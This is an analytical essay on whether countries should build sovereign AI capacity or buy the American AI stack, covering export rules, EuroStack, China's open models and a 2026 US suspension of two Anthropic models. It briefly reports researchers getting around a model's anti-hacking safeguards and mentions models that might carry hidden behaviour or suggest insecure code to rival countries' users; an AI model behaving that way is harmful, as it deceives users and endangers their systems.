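# Should Nations Build Sovereign AI Capacity or Adopt the American AI Stack?

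## What an AI stack contains and who supplies it

Sovereign AI means a state's ability to run and govern the AI it depends on. Users of the phrase differ on how much the state must own. For some it takes a full domestic industry, with home-grown models on home-owned machines. For others it takes only enough control to decide how hospitals, ministries and armies use AI, and to keep those services going if a foreign supplier withdraws. The issue concerns almost every government outside the United States and China, because companies in those two countries provide most of the computing power and most of the leading models. It became more pressing in July 2025, when President Trump ordered his government to promote the "American AI technology stack" abroad, as a bundle of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. (Washington now writes "SI" for "AI": Trump signed an order in September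 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the American AI Exports Program has become the American SI Exports Program.)

A stack is the set of layers needed to run AI: energy and data centres, chips, cloud software, models, data and applications. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), describes a choice between joining the costly race to train the most advanced models and concentrating on putting AI to wide use. A government also has to decide where its electricity, chips and cloud services will come from, and it can choose a different source for each. For example, a health ministry could run a French model on American chips in a data centre that a local telephone company owns. China is another possible source and, the same paper notes, sells cheap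 turnkey AI infrastructure through its Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology projects abroad.

### The layers

AI runs in data centres, which are halls of specialised computers that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Local utilities usually supply the power, and the builder may be a domestic firm, a foreign cloud company or an investor. To own this layer, a country needs capital, land, permits and spare capacity on its grid. Many countries have these or could acquire them. Energy-rich states have an advantage, and Song and colleagues suggest that they use cheap electricity to attract data centres. A country's power supply also limits how many chips it can operate.

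Chips are much harder for a country to make for itself. They do the arithmetic that trains and runs models, and the processing power they supply is called compute. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. Song and colleagues judge that even China, which is investing heavily to catch up, still lacks a supply chain as large and mature as the one around the United States and its allies. So when a smaller country talks of owning its chips, it almost always means chips it has bought. Some buyers also need the US government's approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licence requirements in November to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

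Compute is very unevenly distributed. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Song and colleagues put about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States, 15 per cent in China and roughly 10 per cent everywhere else, mostly in Europe. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI, which leaves around 160 dependent on machines abroad. These shares are based on where the machines are located, so a data centre that Microsoft runs in Sweden adds to Europe's share, and American companies probably control more than 75 per cent. The figures also date from January 2026 at the latest, and large purchases since then may shift them. For example, the agreement in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips.

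Cloud software turns a data centre into a service that many users can share. It assigns work to the machines, stores data and controls who may log in. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business. To own this layer, a country would need a domestic operator whose engineers could run, repair and secure the software without the vendor's help. Few countries have one that can match the American firms on range or price. Many settle for a sovereign cloud, a service that often comes from an American company but adds local control over data, staff or operations. Song and colleagues are sceptical of much of this trade, which they call "sovereignty as a service", because they think it can look like control while making the customer more dependent. How much protection a sovereign cloud gives depends on the contract, especially on whether the local operator could keep the service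 running without the vendor.

A model is a large file of numbers called parameters, or weights, which its developer sets by training it on huge quantities of text, images and other data. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come mostly from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main rivals are Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and other countries have their own developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Training a frontier model from scratch takes billions of dollars in compute, data and engineering talent. Training a smaller model costs far less, and so does fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it further on local material. A country that says it has a national model may therefore have done any of these three things.

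Governments start from a stronger position on data. They already hold health records, court judgments, maps and archives in national languages, much of which no foreign developer has seen. Specialist firms sell labour and software to clean and label this material. To use its own data, a state mostly needs legal authority and sustained administrative work.

Applications are the products people use, such as tools that draft a doctor's notes, check tax returns or advise farmers. Domestic software companies can build them on almost any model, and Song and colleagues see this as a way for countries to get value from AI without paying to train models. But applications are vulnerable to problems in the layers beneath them. If a Ghanaian company builds a tutoring service on an American model and loses access to that model, it still owns its software but can't run the service until it finds a replacement.

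### Hosted models, downloaded weights and chips at home

A government that "has AI" may hold any of three quite different things, and they fail in different ways.

The most common arrangement is access to a hosted model. An official sends a question to the supplier's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The government holds an account and a contract. The supplier decides which version to offer, and it can raise the price, withdraw the model or close the account, either by its own choice or because its government orders it to. In return, the customer can use a frontier model as soon as the supplier offers it, without buying any chips.

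With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the file of parameters and runs it on machines of its choosing. The developer can't recall the file or switch off copies, but it can stop releasing new models, which would leave the customer's copy slowly falling behind the most advanced ones. The customer also needs compute to run the model, so a ministry that runs downloaded weights on a rented American cloud still depends on the cloud company, though no longer on the model's developer.

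Chips on a country's own soil can run any model their owner can obtain, and they keep working through a trade dispute as long as power, spare parts and competent staff are available. Hosting chips gives a country less control than owning them. If an American cloud company owns and operates the data centre, the country's courts have jurisdiction over the building, but the company's engineers still control the machines. A country needs both chips and model weights to run a model.

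A country that was completely cut off could keep running AI only if it had both downloaded weights and chips that it owned and knew how to operate. Services would continue at the level of the last model downloaded. Song and colleagues accept that every country needs some domestic compute of this kind for critical work such as health care and national security, though they think people often overstate how much. Such a reserve falls far short of what a country would need to train a frontier model.

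### The American AI Exports Program

The American offer began with Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The Commerce Department started to carry it out that October with a request for public comment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The detailed rules followed in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), issued by the International Trade Administration, Commerce's export-promotion arm. The call invited proposals from "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams of companies that offer a complete stack without a particular buyer in mind. American officials then present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies as a menu. The stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to reduce other countries' reliance on technology from America's adversaries. A proposal has a better chance if it targets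 a market where buyers are choosing between American products and those of a "country of concern", a category in US defence law that includes China.

Each package must cover five layers, and the International Trade Administration applies different ownership rules to them.

| Layer of the package | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | US content should make up at least 51 per cent of the value |
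| Data pipelines and labelling | No member from a country of concern |
| AI models and systems | Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model |
| Security for models and systems | No member from a country of concern |
| Applications | No member from a country of concern |

The list does not include electricity. Applicants may describe energy and telecommunications needs, but a package can qualify without this information, so a buyer that wants a domestic data centre may have to find the power itself.

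The hardware rule's 51 per cent threshold for US content is a presumption. A package that meets it has no automatic right to approval, and one that falls short can still be approved if the Secretary of Commerce finds it in the national interest. A package that consists largely of chips might need that exception, because US content means value that originates in manufacturing on American soil, and Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips. The model rule also allows an open-weight model with a non-American owner to qualify if an American-owned company deploys, secures and supports it. That would admit a French or Canadian open-weight model, but the rules exclude Chinese ones outright.

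Every consortium needs an American lead company, and the American subsidiary of a foreign parent doesn't qualify. Foreign firms may join as members, and local firms may handle installation, training and maintenance in the buyer's country. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or the largest share of the hardware. The International Trade Administration calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise" and allows it this role only in packages for its home country. A Japanese champion, for example, could supply the largest share of the hardware in a package for Japan but not in one for Vietnam.

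American officials may introduce the consortium behind an approved package to foreign governments and lobby for it. Export-licence applications linked to the package may be processed sooner, and requests for finance may get a priority route to federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank, which, Pillsbury notes, launched an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026. The rules promise "one or more" of these benefits, and only when officials judge them to be in the American interest. They don't guarantee a licence, a loan or advocacy. The help goes to the seller, and a foreign government that chooses an approved package gets no assurance of supply from the designation itself. It would have to get that assurance from the contract or from a separate agreement with Washington. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, wanted the administration to use the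 program as economic statecraft, and not just to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

Consortia had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. The rules set no cap on the number of packages and let unsuccessful applicants revise and resubmit, so the list may well grow. Being on the list doesn't show that a consortium has sold anything.

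Salesforce, the American business-software company, leads one of the 33. Its package runs on Hyperforce, its cloud architecture on US infrastructure. Informatica handles data governance, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) run on models from Salesforce and other companies. The package may formally include all five layers, partly because the International Trade Administration decided to interpret them "expansively". But nothing in Stan's description suggests that the buyer would receive chips or model weights, so the buyer would be getting a hosted service. "Full-stack" describes how much the consortium supplies, and a government has to check separately how much of it the customer will own.

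Several partners in the approved packages are companies that their own countries regard as national assets, including Cohere, a model developer with Canadian public money behind it; NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group; and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. All three countries want domestic AI capacity, and each now has a company taking part in the American export drive. For them, buying an approved package could mean paying a domestic firm for part of the stack and American firms for the rest. How much control the country keeps depends on the domestic firm's role. A firm that installs and maintains American systems gains customers and experience, while one that owns the model or the data centre could keep using it if the consortium broke up.

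Buyers don't have to take a whole package. The April rules allow transactions that use only some of the five layers, and the Department of Commerce has designed the program's second round around partial purchases. In that round, companies form "on-demand" consortia in response to a specific opportunity, and Commerce explains that these need to cover only the layers the deal requires. Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for applications. A government could use this route to buy American chips and run a model of its choice on them, or to rent an American model for a data centre it already owns.

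## The arguments for buying American and for building at home

A government that can buy the stack one layer at a time still has to decide which layers to own. American officials and companies mostly advise other countries to own little below the application layer. Their opponents want countries to own more of the stack, for reasons including industrial profit, language, and fear of being cut off. Hardly anyone thinks a smaller country could build the whole stack itself, and Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, judged this structurally infeasible for almost any country.

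### The case for buying

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, makes the boldest argument for buying in his 2026 essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He imagines a conference where forty governments each pledge a sovereign cloud, a sovereign model and a national champion. In his scenario, they then spend billions on duplicate companies in markets that couldn't support even one. By the time they have rebuilt last year's breakthrough, the leading firms have moved on. His main target is the United Nations, whose secretary-general has described in reports an "irreducible minimum" of AI that every country should command.

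Helberg thinks a company does better by making something new, which gives it the market to itself, than by copying an existing product and entering a crowded market where its margins shrink. He thinks the same holds for countries, so he wants them to specialise and trade, with one partner supplying compute, another minerals, a third talent and a fourth capital. Pax Silica, the coalition of trusted partners that he designed, works on this principle. Each country would keep its own "learning loop", his term for the knowledge its firms and institutions gain by using AI on their own problems. He expects that knowledge to keep growing, while any given model will be obsolete within the year.

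Buying American makes sense if models age quickly, if most national markets are too small to pay for one, and if American suppliers keep selling. For frontier models, the first two conditions seem to hold. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute's paper, illustrates the scale with Colossus 2, a single supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chips probably cost more than the $6 billion xAI raised in a 2024 funding round. Brookings regards many of the aims behind sovereign AI as legitimate but warns of duplicated and stranded public investment. Customers worry more that the suppliers will stop selling.

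OpenAI makes a more political pitch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments. In May 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centres on their own soil, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and raise money for local start-ups, in coordination with the US government. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. The company called this "democratic AI", by which it meant that people direct the technology for themselves, governments can't use it to amass control, and firms compete in a free market. Under this offer, a buyer gets a frontier model years before it could train one, keeps its data at home, and sides with the democracies. But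 the first partner, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of monarchies, so the "democratic" label fits it poorly.

### Testing the case for buying

Helberg's historical evidence is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no national champion to make the radios and base stations. He writes that American companies bought them from allies and focused on the cloud services, software and AI that run over the network. The main suppliers were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. If one of those countries had blocked sales, American carriers could have bought from the other two suppliers.

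A country that buys the leading closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, can choose among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That choice protects it against a price rise or an outage at one company, but not against an order from Washington, because the US government has authority over all three. A hosted model also stops working when the supplier closes the account, whereas a 5G radio on a mast in Ohio keeps working after a dispute with its maker, at least until it needs parts or updates. And the United States was more concerned about 5G than Helberg suggests. In 2022 Congress set aside $1.5 billion to develop open network equipment, partly to widen the choice of suppliers. His analogy does hold for the upper layers, where a country can make money from applications that run on someone else's model, provided it can change models when it has to.

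Helberg also makes two promises that are hard to reconcile. He says that value will flow outward to every country in the ecosystem, and that American firms, alone at the frontier, will keep the high margins and "the commanding heights of the global economy". A finance minister in Jakarta could easily take the second promise as a reason to build at home. It is also unclear what partners may specialise in. *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reported that many foreign governments were asking whether their own chips, models or applications would have a place in the American stack. ITIF thought the question rested on a misunderstanding, since American companies already team up with foreign firms when that makes them more competitive, but this practice leaves the choice of partner with the American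 company.

A government that accepts Helberg's argument may still have little use for the exports program. If Winter-Levy and Tawil are right that the program may only approve what industry would sell anyway, the government could buy the same products without it. They are not opposed to exports in general. A year earlier, *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) proposed a strategy for promoting American AI in the Global South. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, raises a similar doubt about the program because the companies' own sales channels already seem to work well.

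Figures in *America's AI Exports Program*, advice to the Commerce Department from the American think tank IFP, support the criticism. In 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of the money invested in AI data centres outside the United States. The two federal lenders most likely to finance the program have about $305 billion between them for all their work over six years, while IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. IFP therefore wants public money to go to places where American firms are weak or face Chinese rivals, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and to stay out of the European Union and the Gulf. On that reasoning, the program offers a European ministry little that American companies wouldn't sell it anyway, but a federal loan could decide whether a project in a poorer country happens.

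### The case for building

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. His argument is as much cultural as industrial. A people's data record its language, history and common sense, and a model trained on them makes that record useful. In his view, a country that leaves this work to foreigners will end up paying them for products made from its own culture.

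The complaint about language has some merit. According to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, while Arabic makes up less than 1 per cent. But a country could address this gap without owning everything Huang proposes. It could fine-tune an open-weight foreign model on its own archives, or license the archives to an American developer on condition that the model improves. Huang also has a commercial interest in his advice, because Nvidia would sell chips to each of the forty governments whose duplicate data centres Helberg considers a waste. A country that follows Huang's advice will probably still buy American chips, so the two men disagree mainly about the layers above the chips.

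The Trump administration now also uses the term "sovereign AI", offering to help countries build it with American technology, as Chavez (2026) describes in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*. The term is hard to square with Helberg's scorn for digital sovereignty. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) suggests that the administration uses it because the success of its exports program may depend on how it responds to foreign demand for sovereignty.

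Some of the arguments American supporters make for exports also support building at home. IFP recommends that Washington favour American-run cloud services over chip sales to countries that aren't close allies, partly because subscriptions tie commercial success to long-term dependence on American infrastructure ("stickiness") and partly because the provider can revoke access. Builders object to renting for the same two reasons that IFP lists as advantages for the United States. When the administration told Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals its newest models, the order strengthened existing ambitions to build at home, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*.

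### EuroStack and its demands

The European EuroStack movement, which grew out of an event at the European Parliament in September 2024, has turned the case for building into a detailed programme. In *EuroStack*, Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) set out seven layers, from raw materials and chips up to data and AI, and propose a European project for most of them. For chips, they would support RISC-V, an open design standard that anyone may use without depending on one company's technology. A "SovereignCloud" would link medium-sized data centres and public supercomputers under European law, and "SovereignAI" would offer AI as a service. They want a federation of many providers that keeps trading with the world, and they count on strengths Europe already has, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines.

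The best-known figure in the debate is the price of building a European stack. *EuroStack*, a summary by Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that commissioned the underlying study, put it at about €300 billion by 2035, with €10 billion to start. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank that backed the study, described the sum as a fund that would draw on EU, national, philanthropic and private money, so taxpayers wouldn't bear all of it. The total comes to around €30 billion a year for everything from undersea cables to digital identity. That is far too little to match the American cloud companies' spending on AI, and makes sense only as a plan for a smaller, independent alternative.

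The movement has since tried to shift attention away from the €300 billion figure. In *Organizing "Demand Pull", Not Just "Supply Push"*, Caffarra, Charrier and colleagues (2026) call it "a distraction" that let sceptics dismiss the whole idea as an expensive attempt to replace the American giants. They think Europe should redirect the money it already spends, but that this is hard because no company wants to go first. The first to leave an American cloud pays for the move and takes the risk, while its competitors learn from its mistakes. European suppliers therefore get no orders and continue to look immature. This account fits a survey they cite of companies in the German-speaking countries, in which 83 per cent thought it realistic that a cloud provider might restrict or shut off service, but only 57 per cent had a plan for switching.

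Caffarra and colleagues propose that private companies, such as banks or manufacturers, form a buyers' alliance to pool part of their orders and share the cost of moving. This is milder than the movement's original demand. EuroStack (2025) called for public bodies and European firms to be required to buy European for part of their needs. Caffarra and colleagues now rule out mandates for private firms, but they still support the demand in the EuroStack Industry Initiative's *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025) to steer a portion of government orders to European suppliers.

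Bauer, in *EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, notes that small and mid-sized European cloud, open-source and cybersecurity firms lead the campaign for "Buy European" rules, which would bring them business. He argues that the rules would burden public institutions and leave Europe further behind. His point about the conflict of interest is fair, though it applies equally to Nvidia and OpenAI. His economic objection depends on how good the European products are, and on whether guaranteed orders would improve them or let their makers grow lazy. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, report that most European governments long hesitated to discriminate against American companies, partly because they saw few local alternatives, until the Trump administration's hostility and unpredictability made even its friends question American reliability.

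The European Commission took up part of the programme on 3 June 2026, when it proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) presents the proposal as a response to scarce computing capacity and dependence on foreign providers. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a summary by the law firm Eubelius, describes four assurance levels for cloud companies that sell to public bodies. Member states would also aim to give innovative smaller firms at least 25 per cent of their cloud and AI procurement.

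EuroStack's supporters have reason to be disappointed with the cloud proposal. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, its two lower assurance levels stay open to the big American cloud companies, and most public demand falls there. A bidder's "Union added value" can earn at most 15 of 120 points. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, conclude that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European stack. Providers must, however, meet the assurance levels to supply public bodies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that American firms would find the highest levels very hard to reach while the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US companies store abroad, remains in force. A separate reform of public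 purchasing, covered in The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*, would base at least 30 per cent of each evaluation on criteria other than price, and a supplier's European identity could count towards that share. Below the highest assurance levels, the two proposals mainly offer European suppliers an advantage in the scoring. Critics, most of them from outside the EU, call the cloud proposal discriminatory.

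### Dependence as seen from Africa

In Africa, the argument for building at home also draws on the history of colonialism. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI systems made in the West often suit African problems badly. She also argued that importing them deprives local products of a market and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. She is concerned with who defines the problems AI is meant to solve, and a data centre in Nairobi wouldn't address that concern if foreign companies still chose what to build.

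The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) treats infrastructure, data and skills as conditions for everything else. The World Bank estimates that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and a national chatbot is of little use to them. IFP, writing from the seller's side, agrees that power and internet connections in many developing economies are too unreliable for wide use of AI. It warns against building far ahead of demand, citing a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled.

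A country can put power and skills first whichever course it chooses. A reliable grid and trained engineers help a country that rents American models, and it would need both to run its own later. Money spent on them is therefore less likely to be wasted than money spent on a model. But this approach does not answer Birhane's argument in the meantime, and if a country waits for its grid before building, its ministries may have signed long contracts by the time it is ready.

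### The Tony Blair Institute's middle course

The Tony Blair Institute is often listed as a champion of national capacity, and it called for "sovereign AI capabilities" in 2023, but its 2026 paper is less enthusiastic. In the foreword, Blair calls the instinct to do everything at home understandable but wrong, because self-sufficiency costs too much, takes too long and is impossible for most countries. He adds that a country without access to the best systems will come to depend on countries that have it. The institute still supports some domestic compute for critical services. It has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud services to governments.

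In their paper, Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay and colleagues describe the choice as a trilemma. A state wants control, which takes domestic investment; capability, which mostly comes from global suppliers; and coherence, so that its regulation, industrial policy, budget and diplomacy support the same goals. The researchers say that no state can maximise all three. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted export controls and limits on its work with China to get advanced American compute, gaining capability but losing some freedom elsewhere. The tension between control and capability is clear. Coherence fits less neatly, since it is partly a matter of good administration, and a well-run government could presumably have more of it without giving up control or capability.

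From the trilemma comes a scheme that they call "Control, Steer, Depend", which a government applies separately to each layer.

- **Control** means ownership, legal authority or exclusive command over systems too important to outsource. Japan's investment in its FugakuNEXT supercomputer is an example.
- **Steer** means shaping what others supply, through regulation, procurement, standards and partnerships. A state needs market power or credibility for this, and without them its steering may be only symbolic.
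- **Depend** means relying on foreign suppliers. A "maker" negotiates joint development or a transfer of technology, as Brazil has done in research laboratories shared with China. A "taker" adopts a finished system that it can't change or audit.

The scheme is useful mainly because it requires a ministry to specify which layer it is talking about. Blair's advice on bargaining is also close to Helberg's, since both want countries to specialise. Helberg expects specialisation to make partners richer, while Blair wants it to ensure that other countries would hurt themselves by cutting them off. The institute's press release, *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), gives the example of the Nordic countries, whose climate makes data centres cheaper to cool. This advantage is useful but gives them little leverage, since a cloud company can pay more for cooling elsewhere. The Netherlands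 has far more leverage through ASML, but few countries have anything comparable.

### From BritGPT to public compute

Britain has already moved from favouring building at home to favouring buying American. In February 2023 Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, told a committee of MPs that the country should invest in its own large language models or risk falling behind. The idea became known as BritGPT. That March the government promised about £900 million for a supercomputer and a public pool of AI chips, and it soon gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce whose tasks included securing "sovereign capabilities". No state-built rival to ChatGPT followed, and the taskforce turned to testing other developers' models for dangers and became the AI Safety Institute.

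Some in Parliament were openly sceptical of sovereign AI by 2024. Sarfraz, a member of the House of Lords, wrote that truly sovereign AI could not exist because talent, chips and training data come from around the world. He preferred to work on sovereign data policies and international safety rules. He is right about how companies make AI, but that doesn't settle the question of dependence, because one government can still be able to stop the final product even when the supply chain crosses dozens of borders.

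British policy then settled on owning computers and renting AI models. The new Labour government shelved the planned supercomputer in August 2024 and revived it in June 2025. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, it promised to expand public research compute twentyfold by 2030, and it later set up a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies. Ministers signed a partnership with OpenAI in July 2025. That September they signed a technology agreement with the United States, and American companies announced large data-centre investments alongside it. Even the public machines rely on American suppliers. Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Bristol, runs on Nvidia chips.

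### China's rival offer

For many developing countries, the nearer alternative to American AI is Chinese, though much of this debate assumes it is something made at home. China supplies cheap infrastructure through its Digital Silk Road, as well as open-weight models that are free to download. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, Lawfare reported that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. This is weak evidence of what ministries use, but it shows that developers who can easily switch often choose Chinese models. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and promised to share China's experience with developing countries.

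This rivalry gives American officials a reason to hurry. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the US lead as a narrow and probably closing window in which to influence how AI spreads. The rivalry also makes Helberg's argument less persuasive. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria can play two suppliers off against each other, and IFP expects them to, whereas Helberg describes forty governments choosing between American products and bad copies. With a credible Chinese bid, they might get a lower price or better terms from an American company. They may lose that leverage once they sign a contract, however. The Emirates had to limit Chinese collaboration to get American compute, though Singapore has so far kept working with both sides.

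Free model weights let builders skip the most expensive step. A country can fine-tune a Chinese model in its own language and run it on its own machines, so much of Helberg's complaint about forty costly copies no longer applies. This option also weakens the case for training a national model from scratch. But the country then relies on Chinese companies for the next version. Owning the machines also doesn't remove the risk, raised by Barasa, Tay and colleagues, that a model has hidden behaviour or is more likely to suggest insecure code to users in rival countries.

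China's offer is weakest in chips, where its industry still trails, so IFP worries that customers will buy only American hardware and run Chinese software on it. Washington would then get only part of the sale it wants. The customer would get a service that neither government could switch off on its own, though either could withhold the next generation of chips or models.

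## Whether Washington can cut a customer off

A customer of the American stack needs to know how quickly an order from Washington would stop the service and what would still work the next day. Both answers differ for each layer of the stack.

A hosted model stops as soon as its supplier obeys an order from the Commerce Department, and every program that relies on the model fails. Many organisations use a model without noticing, because software they bought for another purpose sends text to it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, told companies to trace all such connections, including tools that automatically adopt a supplier's newest model. Customers whose software allows it can switch to another model quickly, but the firm warned that they may first need to check the replacement against data rules,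 customer contracts and sector regulations.

If Washington cuts them off, owners of installed chips can keep running them but immediately lose new deliveries, replacement parts, software updates and help from the vendor's engineers. Their capacity then shrinks as chips fail, probably over years. American law also applies to the chips abroad. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, requires the owner of a foreign data centre to get a licence if it starts selling large amounts of computing to Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Centres that already did so had 90 days to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". That penalty suggests that Washington's leverage over owners of installed chips comes mainly from its control of future supply. If an American company operates the machines, however, Washington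 can order it to close a customer's account, as it can with a hosted model.

A government cannot recall model weights that have already been downloaded, but it can restrict who may lawfully use them. Washington has recently debated limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to GPPi.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released these two versions of one underlying model three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.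 According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers who could switch fell back to a weaker model.

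The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic called the finding minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. Anthropic also had a bad relationship with the administration. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment.

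Access came back in stages, with Americans first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

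*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that lays out the conditions of the settlement. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked it to, which shows that Washington can delay a foreign customer's access without issuing an order.

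### A kill switch, or a mistake made in haste

Some European lawmakers called the shutdown proof that Washington holds a "kill switch". Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said it "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks this reading is overblown. He thinks the administration reacted hastily to an alleged gap in the safeguards and used export controls because it had no other tool. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so in ways that hurt America less than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling.

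The record supports Reiners on motive. The order singled out no ally, nothing suggests that Washington attached a demand on any ally, and Americans lost access too. Anthropic had also just filed for a stock-market listing, and Kahn noted that the episode could put investors off. But a German insurer whose software stopped working that Friday night would have lost the same service whatever Washington intended. Haste may be harder to guard against than hostility, because a government on good terms with Washington can still lose access through an order about somebody else's security problem. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that he couldn't make sense of an administration that would sell advanced chips to China but bar Britain from the best American models.

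Harm to Americans may restrain Washington less next time. Americans lost access in June because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, and suppliers have good reason to build such checks into their products. Once suppliers have these checks, a similar order could spare American customers, and Washington could keep it in place longer because it would face less pressure at home.

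### The guarantee Europe asked for

The European Union tried to get protection through diplomacy. When Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, his main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced chips and models. Reiners reports that he returned without even an informal one. The Union had, however, received an informal assurance that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls on products such as ASML's chip-making machines, which had persuaded France to drop its objections to joining.

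Other partners wanted a say in the controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should take part in the process, so that they apply similar standards and don't have the rules imposed on them. The G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, but by October Reiners judged that American controls on frontier models had only tightened.

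European access to the most sensitive models has improved a little. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Washington may not be solely responsible for that delay, since Anthropic had itself chosen to release Mythos 5 to only a few partners.

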